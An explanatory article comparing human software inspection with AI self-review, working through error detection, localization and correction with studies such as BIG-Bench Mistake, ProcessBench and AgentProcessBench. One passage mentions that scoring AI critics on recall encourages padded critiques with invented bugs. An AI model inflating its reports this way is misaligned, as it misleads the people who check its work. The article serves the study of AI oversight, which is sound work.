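# Why finding errors is harder than fixing them for AI self-review

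## Software inspection, AI self-review and the three steps of error removal

Self-review is the review of a piece of work by the person or program that made it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a great deal of it, checking the answers and code they write. They often miss errors that they could fix if told where the errors were. People also have trouble finding errors, and software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name of inspection. Errors may be hard for any reader to find, and harder still for the author. These two difficulties are easy to confuse, and both may affect people as well as models.

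A small sum shows what the work consists of. A customer buys 12 notebooks at 4 euros each, gets a quarter off the price, and pays 5 euros for delivery. Someone works out the bill:

1. The notebooks cost 12 × 4 = 48.
2. A quarter of 48 is 14.
3. The reduced price is 48 − 14 = 34.
4. With delivery, the bill is 34 + 5 = 39.

The bill should come to 41, not 39. The first step is *detection*, which means judging that something in the work is wrong. A reader can do this without checking each line, by noticing that three quarters of 48 is 36 and that adding 5 gives 41. *Localization* means saying where the error is, and in a chain of steps it means naming the first wrong one. Here that is line 2. Lines 3 and 4 also contain wrong numbers, but each follows correctly from the line above it, so a reader who blames line 4 has detected the error without locating it. *Correction* means producing a right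 version of the faulty part, which here means replacing 14 with 12 and then changing the results in lines 3 and 4 to 36 and 41.

Finding the error takes more work than fixing it. Correcting line 2 takes one division, and the later lines follow from the result. Locating the error means checking lines that turn out to be correct, and a reader who does not know how many errors there are cannot stop at the first. The reader can skip localization by reworking the whole sum, but must then judge which of the two answers to keep. Much AI self-review works this way.

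Li (2026), as summarized in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), divides self-correction by language models into the same three abilities. Errors in this sense include what inspection studies call defects or faults and programmers call bugs. The artifact is the thing under review, whether a program, a specification or a written answer.

### Fagan's inspection

Michael Fagan first worked in hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the parts and manufacturing the batch again. Fagan (2002) recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* that teams of engineers who read hardware designs after exhaustive testing still found many errors the tests had missed. He moved to software development in 1971 and tried the same approach there, despite some ridicule from his colleagues at IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976)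 set out the method now named after him.

Four people is a good size for an inspection team. The moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The others are the program's designer, its coder, and a tester. If one person both designed and coded the program, a coder from a similar project fills the fourth place.

After an overview of the material, each member studies it alone, using a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections and checklists of clues to those errors. The team then meets for at most two hours. One member paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others raise questions. They pursue a question only until they recognize an error. The moderator records the error and classifies its type and severity, and the team continues without looking for a solution.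 The moderator issues a written report within a day. The designer or coder then fixes every error in the report, and the moderator checks that the fixes are right. If the fixes changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Inspection has a group made up mostly of other people find the errors, and leaves the author to fix them. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for organizations considering the method, assigns the steps this way. It also has someone other than the developer read the material aloud, because the developer's interpretation might hide an error. The author stays in the room, and Wiegers's *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections* gives the usual rule that authors may look for errors in their own work but may not serve as moderator, reader or recorder. This takes away the control of the reading that an author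 normally has in a walk-through, the looser kind of review that inspection competed with, where the author leads colleagues through the work.

Fagan justified the ban on fixing during the meeting separately, arguing that a team works best with one objective at a time. He adds in his later history that, in experiments at IBM, error detection fell significantly when a meeting took on even one more objective. He gives no figures for that drop, but he reports that in one IBM comparison of the method as a whole, inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than code that had gone through walk-throughs.

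Fagan, who invented inspections, drew his evidence from his own company. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) concluded that studies often overstated the benefits of inspections and understated the costs. One release of an AT&T telephone switch could require about 1,500 inspections, and Porter and colleagues estimated that inspections lengthened one such release from 60 weeks to 70. They also doubted the value of the inspection meeting. Fagan reported that reviewers found far fewer errors while preparing alone than in the meeting, but Porter and colleagues cite several later studies in which preparation found most of the errors. Votta had even proposed that the author talk to each reviewer separately instead. If the later studies are right, much of an inspection's benefit comes from several people reading alone, which is also the part that a set of language models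 could most easily copy.

### Forms of AI self-review

The simplest form of AI self-review takes place in the conversation that produced the work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts, one for each step. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again with the feedback in view. The reviewer sees everything that led to the first answer, including whatever caused any error in it.

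Fresh-session review removes that history. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests a version in which the same model starts a new session and receives only the artifact and a standard review prompt. Song puts the artifact at about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the conversation that produced it at 50,000 or more. Some versions also supply the original request. Without it, a reviewer can spot a contradiction in the artifact but has no direct way to tell whether the artifact does what the user wanted.

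In cross-model review, one model reviews another's work. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed them. This is not strictly self-review, and the results are hard to interpret because a new reviewer may be better or worse at reviewing as well as more independent.

The most widely used form of AI self-review in industry is probably a coding agent, a model that can open files and run programs, that reviews proposed code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's agent, which reviews every proposed change inside the company and by October 2025 was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. *Bringing Code Review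 to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a team of agents examines nearly every change at Anthropic. The agents search for errors in parallel, check one another's findings to filter out mistaken reports, and rank the rest, but people still decide whether to approve the change.

Not all of these products keep Fagan's separation between finding errors and fixing them. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a command that reviews a programmer's changes locally, with an option to apply its findings immediately without going through the programmer. The command used to run inside the working conversation and now runs in its own context window. This is a step towards fresh-session review, although the only stated benefit is that the review no longer fills up the conversation. Researchers have sometimes kept the separation deliberately. Under the critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic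 Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the model must list demonstrable errors and may not write a new answer, the same rule Fagan set for inspection meetings.

### Recall, false alarms and regressions

Recall is the share of the errors present before a review that the review finds. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and expressed it as a percentage. In his example, a business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing and six months of use brought the total to 46, for a recall of 82 percent. That total includes only the errors found by then, so the true recall may have been lower.

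Planting errors solves this problem, because the experimenter knows the total. Song planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts. A fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 produced an average of 4.5 findings per artifact, of which 1.4 matched a planted error, a recall of about 27 percent. The other 3.1 count as false alarms, meaning reported errors that are not errors. That count is probably somewhat too high, because it would include any real errors that nobody had planted. By contrast, Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it incorrect, so the two figures measure different things.

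Recall alone is a poor guide to a reviewer's worth. Someone who marks all four lines of the notebook bill as wrong has caught the error and has perfect recall. The author, however, now has to check every line, which was the job in the first place. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of a reported finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

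Suppose a program has 100 lines, five of them wrong, and a reviewer flags every line. Suppose also that finding a real error saves an hour, checking a flag takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another minute through distraction. Only 5 percent of the flags are right, so the average flag saves 3 minutes but uses 5 minutes for checking and 0.95 minutes for distraction, a net loss of about three minutes. If half the flags were right, each would save more than 24 minutes on average.

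For this reason, OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in the reviewer that its engineers use. For the automated checks that grade code during training, it prefers to catch as many errors as possible and tolerate false alarms. The right balance depends on who has to check the reported errors. Scoring reviews on recall alone also encourages padding. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of models that write critiques of code, long critiques tended to score higher on the measures closest to recall, and the human raters scored invented bugs and nitpicks separately.

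A regression is something that was right before a review and wrong after it. A reviewer that only reports errors cannot cause one directly, because someone has to act on the report. Fagan called these "bad fixes", and his follow-up step exists partly to catch them. In AI self-review, the same model usually finds and fixes the errors, and regressions can outweigh the gains. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of grade-school mathematics problems. It got 95.5 percent right at first, 91.5 percent after one round of self-review and 89.0 percent after two. When the researchers instead used the answer key to stop the review wherever the answer was already right, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. The answer key replaced the model's own error detection and also made regressions impossible, so the contrast mixes two effects. GPT-4 is now old, but regressions still occur. *A Training-Free Regeneration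 Paradigm* (2026) reports that four rounds of one self-correction method turned 13.95 percent of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 4.48 percent for the method it proposes.

Small rates of harm matter because of the arithmetic that *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sets out. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before review, *r* the share of wrong answers that review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

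(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, a review that corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones gains 30 right answers. If it also spoils 4 percent of the right ones, it loses 36, leaving fewer right answers than before. The more accurate the first draft, the smaller the share of right answers a review can spoil before it does net harm. At the same repair rate, that share is about 3.3 percent when initial accuracy is 90 percent and about 1.6 percent when it is 95 percent.

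### Four questions for the comparison

Porter and colleagues classify software inspections by team size, number of sessions and how the reviewers read, among other things. Anyone who sets up AI review faces versions of the same choices. Four findings from the research on human reviewers seem worth testing on AI models.

The most basic question is about author blindness, whether people miss more errors in their own work than equally skilled readers miss in the same work, and whether a model misses more in its own output than in identical text from another source. Another is how much each extra reviewer adds, and whether diversity helps, either in reviewers' backgrounds or, for models, in their training. A third is whether checklists, which were part of the method in 1976, help reviewers find more errors or mostly move their attention from one kind of error to another. Fagan also recommended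 limits on the inspection rate, the amount of material a team reads per hour. The last question is whether reviewers find more errors when they read more slowly, and what would count as slow reading for a model.

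## The BIG-Bench Mistake experiment: finding an error against fixing a located one

In early 2023, many researchers expected that a language model could improve its work by rereading it, because they assumed that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, then commented on it and rewrote it for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the rewritten versions scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the drafts. The largest gains came on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste, such as writing a reply in a conversation.

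Grade-school mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions amounted to "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5 points. Even this optimistic paper therefore contained a sign that finding errors was harder than fixing them.

Huang and colleagues then showed that two other well-known methods owed their gains to an answer key, which told the model when to stop revising. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent with the key. Without it, one round of self-review cut accuracy to 38.1 percent. The key accounts for much of the gain on a multiple-choice test because a model that retries only its wrong answers can reach the right option by elimination. They also found a flaw in one of the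 *Self-Refine* tasks, which asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words. The original instructions did not clearly require every word to appear. When Huang and colleagues stated that requirement at the start, the first draft covered 81.8 percent of the words, more than the 67 percent *Self-Refine* had reached after revision. Self-review then lowered the figure to 75.1 percent.

These totals cannot show whether the models failed at finding errors or at fixing them. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out how many answers could have been repaired or spoiled. In the mathematics test described earlier, one round of self-review reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. Nine answers were wrong initially, so GPT-4 could have repaired up to nine and spoiled between eight and 17. When the answer key limited revision to wrong answers, GPT-4 could not spoil any right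 ones, so its four extra right answers must all be repairs. The other five wrong answers stayed wrong even though the key had identified them.

### The traces and their labels

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated the two abilities. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces, the written steps by which a model reaches an answer. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote all of them, one step at a time, on five kinds of puzzle:

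- sorting words alphabetically
- tracking objects that people swap
- deducing an order from clues
- multistep arithmetic
- completing a sequence of brackets, a task known as Dyck languages

The researchers chose puzzles that PaLM 2 did badly on and that need no expert knowledge to check. For each of the first four, they selected 255 traces with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one. The bracket puzzle supplied the other 986 traces, and the experiments used a subset of those with a similar balance.

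At least three people read each trace and stopped at the first wrong step, except for the bracket traces, which a program labelled. The readers agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is complete agreement.

A trace can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 had to sort *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*. Its fourth step left out *hypochlorite*, but its fifth gave all four words in the right order. Of the 300 deduction puzzle traces, 294 contain a mistake and 45 reach the right answer, so at least 39 do both. In arithmetic, annotators found mistakes in only 238 traces, but 255 had wrong answers, so at least 17 traces with wrong answers have no labelled mistake.

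### How well the models located mistakes

Tyen and colleagues tested five models, each with three worked examples in the prompt, and used three prompting methods to ask for the first mistake. In whole-trace prompting, the model read the whole trace and named the step with the first mistake or answered that there was none. In step-by-step prompting, it judged each step right or wrong, seeing only the trace up to that point. In reasoned step-by-step prompting, it also wrote out its reasoning before each judgment. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right step or correctly reported no mistake.

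GPT-4 did best, averaging 52.87 percent across the five puzzles under plain step-by-step prompting. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.33 percent, PaLM 2 at most 24.65 percent, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini Pro less than 17 percent. Scores varied widely by puzzle. With reasoned judgments, GPT-4 scored 90.67 percent on the shuffled objects and 10.33 percent on the deduction puzzles.

More checking also produced more false alarms. The table lists GPT-4's accuracy first on traces without a mistake, then on traces with one.

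| Puzzle | Whole trace | Step by step | Reasoned step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 88% / 28% | 82% / 39% | 59% / 31% |
| Shuffled objects | 83% / 59% | 83% / 63% | 80% / 92% |
| Logical deduction | 100% / 39% | 100% / 67% | 0% / 11% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 53% / 42% | 47% / 42% | 27% / 45% |
| Dyck languages | 98% / 7% | 79% / 41% | 14% / 44% |

The figures for error-free traces come from small samples, with only six traces for logical deduction, but the decline appears in every row. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional output gives the model another chance to report a mistake. For example, if a reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will pass a correct five-step trace 77 percent of the time but a correct 24-step trace only 29 percent of the time. The number of judgments cannot be the whole explanation, though.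 Plain and reasoned step-by-step prompting require the same number, yet GPT-4's accuracy on error-free bracket traces fell from 79 percent with plain prompting to 14 percent with reasoned prompting. Writing out a reason for each judgment seems to have made GPT-4 more likely to report a mistake.

The researchers also checked whether reporting a mistake anywhere in a trace indicated that the final answer was wrong. They used a weighted F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reports that are right. Calling every answer wrong would score 78, because 85 percent of them were. GPT-4 scored between 62 and 86 with the two plain methods, often little better than that baseline and sometimes worse. But this was a flawed test of detection, because on the deduction puzzles even a perfect mistake finder would score only about 82, since it would also flag the many right answers that came from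 faulty traces.

### Restarting from the mistake

To test correction alone, Tyen and colleagues took the location from the labels and had PaLM 2 redo its own traces from that point. They call the procedure backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 writes a trace at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness.
2. The label gives the first mistaken step. If there is none, the trace stays as it is.
3. PaLM 2 sees the question and the steps before the mistake, and writes the next step again at temperature 1, which allows more variety. It produces eight versions.
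4. The procedure selects a version that differs from the original step.
5. PaLM 2 writes the remaining steps at temperature 0.

In the notebook bill, this would keep line 1, rewrite line 2 until it gave something other than 14, and then work out lines 3 and 4 again. A new line 2 that gave 12 would fix the bill, but one that gave 16 would also count as different and leave the bill wrong. Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that knowing where a mistake is differs from knowing the right answer. PaLM 2 gets another attempt from a well-chosen starting point, without being told that it made a mistake.

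Another attempt might help wherever it starts, so the researchers also restarted traces from random steps.

| Puzzle | Average steps | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Wrong answers repaired: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
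| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

Over all five puzzles, these rates amount to 403 of 1,524 wrong answers repaired using the mistake's true location, and 190 using a random one. The true location therefore roughly doubled the repairs. The advantage was greatest in the long bracket traces, where a random choice rarely lands on the right step. Random restarts did fairly well on short traces, partly because they landed on the mistake more often. A restart just before the mistake can also remove it by luck, since PaLM 2 rewrites everything after that point.

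### The net effect of a review

The earlier formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*, also applies to backtracking. Here *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* is the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* is the share of right answers broken. On the shuffled objects task, *r* was 43.92 percent and *h* was 6.67 percent. Tyen and colleagues give two examples. If half the answers start out right, the gain is 0.5 × 43.92 − 0.5 × 6.67, or 18.6 points, and accuracy rises to 68.6 percent. If 99 percent start out right, the change is 0.01 × 43.92 − 0.99 × 6.67, or −6.2 points, and accuracy falls to 92.8 percent.

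The review breaks even when initial accuracy equals

*r* ÷ (*r* + *h*).

The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87 percent for shuffled objects, 76 percent for logical deduction, 73 percent for brackets and 68 percent for word sorting. A model that starts above the break-even point for a task loses accuracy by backtracking, even when human labels show where each mistake is. Arithmetic was the only task where backtracking did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones.

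Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that repeated review moves accuracy towards the break-even point from either side, if the two rates stay the same from round to round. At the shuffled-object rates, a second round would take the model that began at 50 percent from 68.6 to 77.8, and the one that began at 99 percent from 92.8 to 89.8. The researchers report a close fit between their formula and five rounds of self-review on eight models. They had the models answer the question again without any labels, so the result may not carry over to backtracking.

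This is why strong models can look like poor self-reviewers. An earlier study by the same group, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured how often models spoiled right answers and corrected wrong ones in grade-school mathematics. The small model Llama3-8B changed 8.3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent because it corrected 44.9 percent of its many wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2 percent of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent.

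Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked Llama3-8B the question again, it corrected 29.3 percent of its wrong answers and changed 9.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, averaged over three tests. A prompt to look for errors raised these rates to 48.7 percent and 32.2 percent. A prompt encouraging confidence lowered both.

The figure of 92.8 percent is uncertain because the 6.67 percent breakage rate comes from only three traces out of 45. One more or fewer would change the result to 90.6 or 95.0 percent. The figure may also be too pessimistic. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The share of wrong answers repaired is the share that the reviewer flags times the share of flagged answers that the model then gets right. The share of right answers broken is the share flagged times the share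 of flagged answers that the model then gets wrong. On the shuffled objects task, 260 traces contained a mistake and 255 had a wrong answer, so probably only five of the 45 right answers came from a faulty trace. Restarting those five broke three. A model that was right 99 percent of the time would presumably write fewer faulty traces that still reached the right answer, so backtracking would restart, and break, fewer of its right answers.

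### How accurate a locator has to be

Everyday work doesn't come with human labels marking the errors, so Tyen and colleagues simulated locators that gave the true location a set percentage of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most of the puzzles, once the locator was 60 to 70 percent accurate, the share of wrong answers fixed was larger than the share of right answers broken. GPT-4 located errors with 52.87 percent accuracy, which is below that range.

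The threshold is only a rough guide, because comparing the two shares directly assumes that half the answers were right at first. A model that is right nine times out of ten needs a repair rate nine times its breakage rate, and in these experiments only arithmetic reached that ratio, even with the true error locations. However, restarts at random steps repaired a larger share than they broke on three of the five puzzles, so the requirement was lower for some tasks.

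The researchers also trained a small model, PaLM 2 Otter, to judge whether a step was correct. They trained it on four puzzles and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each puzzle. Otter located mistakes better than the much larger PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five, scoring 33.57 percent to Unicorn's 10.98 on the brackets, but its best result was 37.67 percent, far below the threshold. That comparison used whole-trace prompting for Unicorn. With reasoned judgments, Unicorn reached 55.67 percent on the shuffled objects, well ahead of Otter. With plain step-by-step judgments, it reached 38 percent on logical deduction, compared with Otter's 6. Against Unicorn's best prompt for each puzzle, Otter still did better on three of the five, which is a useful result for a small model on puzzles it wasn't trained on.

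### Testing the paper's title

"Cannot find" was too strong even in 2023, since GPT-4 scored 90.67 percent on one puzzle. Later benchmarks have tested newer models on harder traces, and GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

The paper contrasts the models with its untrained annotators, who agreed almost completely about where the mistakes were. But the annotators' screen showed the right answer to each puzzle and let them highlight a word everywhere it appeared, while the models had only the question and the trace. Someone who knows that a sum should come to 41 can already tell that a trace with a different answer is wrong, and only has to find where. The agreement shows that the mistakes were clear once people knew the answer, but not how often they would have found them without it.

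The claim that models "can correct" errors needs more qualification. Even when PaLM 2 was given the true error location, 1,121 of the 1,524 wrong answers (about 74 percent) stayed wrong. This may be partly because backtracking is a crude correction method. It accepts any step that differs from the original, makes only one attempt, and does nothing about new mistakes in later steps. A model told that its step was wrong and allowed several attempts might well do better. The experiment therefore gives a low estimate of what PaLM 2 could fix, but it does not show that fixing was easy.

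The contrast between finding and fixing also mixes two models, because the best finding scores belong to GPT-4, while PaLM 2 did all the fixing. For PaLM 2 alone, the contrast nearly disappears. When it gave reasoning with its judgments, it identified the right step in about 24 percent of faulty traces, averaged over the puzzles. When the labels gave it the step, it repaired about 28 percent of wrong answers. The two percentages measure different things, but they give little reason to call one ability robust and the other absent. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that knowing the correct location roughly doubles what a restart achieves and that the models of 2023 could not reliably find it.

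The experiment also doesn't show author blindness. GPT-4 was reading PaLM 2's traces, so its failures can't be explained by having written them. Only PaLM 2 read its own traces, and it did worse than GPT-4, but it may have been worse at finding errors in any trace. Tyen and colleagues also expected PaLM 2's scores to be biased, because they had picked the traces according to whether it got the answer right. Other researchers have since tested models for author blindness directly.

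### When self-correction works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and also concluded that the hard part is producing reliable feedback. They set aside studies that relied on an answer key and treated gains over a poorly prompted first draft as inflated. Among the rest, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback.

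They identified conditions under which self-correction works. One is reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. Another is extensive training in giving feedback, for which most studies used large datasets, often with more than 100,000 examples. Self-correction can also work without outside help when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list one person at a time. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. The assumption of early 2023, that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it, holds for such tasks.

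*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* says that outside feedback that only flags an error achieves almost nothing if the model never learned the fact it needs. When a model has to identify an obscure chemical, its second attempt is about as likely to fail as its first. Correction is the harder step in this case, and better detection does not raise accuracy unless the reviewer also supplies the missing fact. The puzzles given to PaLM 2 avoided this problem because they included all the information needed to solve them.

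Results from newer models fit the survey's account. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on logical formulas, where finding true and false values that satisfy every condition is hard but checking them is simple. Self-review raised accuracy from 97 to 100 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 34.6 to 65.0 percent for a much weaker Mistral model, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the problems. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75 percent of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25 percent. The study did not compare self-review with using the same computation to generate several independent answers. Huang and colleagues had made that comparison for a debate among copies of GPT-3.5, which reached 83.0 percent on grade-school mathematics, while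 a majority vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2 percent.

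## Later tests of locating and fixing errors in reasoning and agent runs

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly identified the step with the error in about half of the puzzle traces that Tyen and colleagues gave it. The best models of 2026 are far better at finding errors in mathematics. They are less accurate on science and logic than on mathematics, and they still often pick the wrong step when they read the record of an agent's work.

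### First errors in mathematics, science and logic

The standard test is ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems that Zheng and colleagues collected from 12 language models. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as sound, and a model under test has to do the same. If it names the right step in a share *e* of the faulty solutions and clears a share *c* of the sound ones, its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

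F1 = 2 × *e* × *c* ÷ (*e* + *c*).

A model that approves everything scores 0, because *e* is 0. One that locates 60 percent of the errors and approves 90 percent of the sound solutions scores 72.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, report scores of 84.4 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with both models reasoning at length before they answered. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher when it was also given a correct solution to each problem. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested it this way on 200 solutions from two of the easier parts of ProcessBench. It identified the exact step containing the error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and cleared 97 of 100 sound ones, for an F1 of about 91. Supplying the correct solution made sense because Theron wanted a grader, but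 a reviewer of new work doesn't have one.

Scores drop outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues built a set of 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logic, on which Gemini averaged 64.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9. These solutions are about twice as long as those in ProcessBench, and Gemini did worst (50.1) on deductive problems, which have the longest solutions. The labels are also less certain. Three annotators discussed their disagreements for up to two rounds, but one was still outvoted on 8 to 28 percent of the solutions, depending on the subject, so a model that disagrees with the majority label on those solutions may sometimes be right.

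False alarms remain a large part of the problem. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 blamed a step before the real first error in 41.7 percent of the faulty solutions and overlooked the error in another 18.1 percent, so it correctly located the first error in only about 40 percent. For calculation errors, misses were more common than false alarms. GPT-5.5 overlooked 43.2 percent of these errors, presumably because it can't reliably redo a sum without writing it out. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average score by almost nine points but Gemini's by less than one.

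### One early mistake in an agent's run

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs in which agents looked up facts, researched questions on the web, called software tools or served customers under a company's rules. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is a reasonable attempt that makes no progress, such as opening a dead link.

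The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, agreed with the labels on 81.6 percent of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8 percent of runs. Its step score is close to the 84 percent agreement that a separate group of annotators reached when they relabelled 100 of the runs without the model-written suggestions the original annotators had seen. Fan and colleagues do not report how often the two groups agreed on the first error.

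They suggest that one early mistake causes others, so a judge can easily see that the later steps are wrong without seeing where the trouble began. Their labelling rule also widens the gap, because it counts every later step that depends on a wrong step as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If step 4 of a ten-step run is wrong and makes all the later steps wrong, a judge who notices the problem only at step 5 labels nine of the ten steps correctly but gets the first error wrong. Some of the difference between 81.6 and 65.8 would therefore appear even if judges were never more than one step late.

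A reader who blames line 4 of the notebook bill makes the same mistake on a small scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that ordinary step-by-step checking has this weakness built in. The checker asks whether each step follows from the ones before it and blames the first that fails. A wrong but plausible step gets through, and a later one takes the blame. Their method, PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin), works backwards as well:

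1. For each step, a model judges whether it follows from what came before and, separately, whether it supports the step after it.
2. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, the model breaks that stretch into smaller steps and checks it again.
3. The model lists up to five suspects, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.
4. It then chooses the most likely source from the list.

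PRO helped most where errors could carry through many steps. On sums over triangles of numbers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.4 with forward checking and 98.4 with PRO at a depth of two. At a depth of eight, it scored 46.6 with forward checking and 56.5 with PRO. On grade-school problems from ProcessBench, the share of errors located was at most six points higher with PRO than with forward checking, and for one of the four models it was no higher. In medical reasoning, the share was 8 to 15 points higher with PRO, but PRO also wrongly faulted more of the sound traces, and no model using it located more than 42 percent of the errors.

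Researchers who study failed agent runs describe the same difficulty. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls it downstream contamination, and *DeFA* (2026) reports that its method's exact-step accuracy falls when the method loses information about how errors spread. Scores are still low. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the decisive step in 46.0 percent of runs by automatically generated teams and 29.1 percent of runs by hand-built teams. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have made the run succeed, so it may not be the first error.

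Such percentages are hard to compare because they depend on where errors tend to occur. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a study of AI agents doing scientific work, 68.1 percent of the faulty runs went wrong at the first tool call, so anyone who always blamed that call would score 68.1 percent without examining the runs. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), solutions to difficult mathematics problems tend to go wrong in the middle, so always blaming the first step would rarely be correct.

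### Correcting a solution in order to locate its error

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek*, found that models are often better at locating an error if they correct the solution first. They gave six models wrong solutions, presented as students' work, and asked for the first wrong step. In one condition, the model saw only the problem and the student's solution. In another, it also saw a correct reference solution. In a third, it first used the reference to rewrite the student's solution, keeping the student's approach and changing only what was necessary, and then looked for the error with the rewritten version in view.

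| Model | Grade school: no reference | Grade school: reference | Grade school: rewritten | Harder problems: no reference | Harder problems: reference | Harder problems: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
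| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

One of their examples shows why a reference solution can be of little help in finding an error. A space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the question is how many kitchens there are altogether. The reference divides 72 by 3, subtracts 19 and multiplies the resulting 5 by 3, giving 15. The student sets up an equation with an unknown *x*, works out that *x* is 5, and stops there. The two solutions use different methods and have hardly a line in common, so comparing them doesn't show where the mistake is. The rewritten version keeps the student's first five steps and changes the sixth, which is where the error is.

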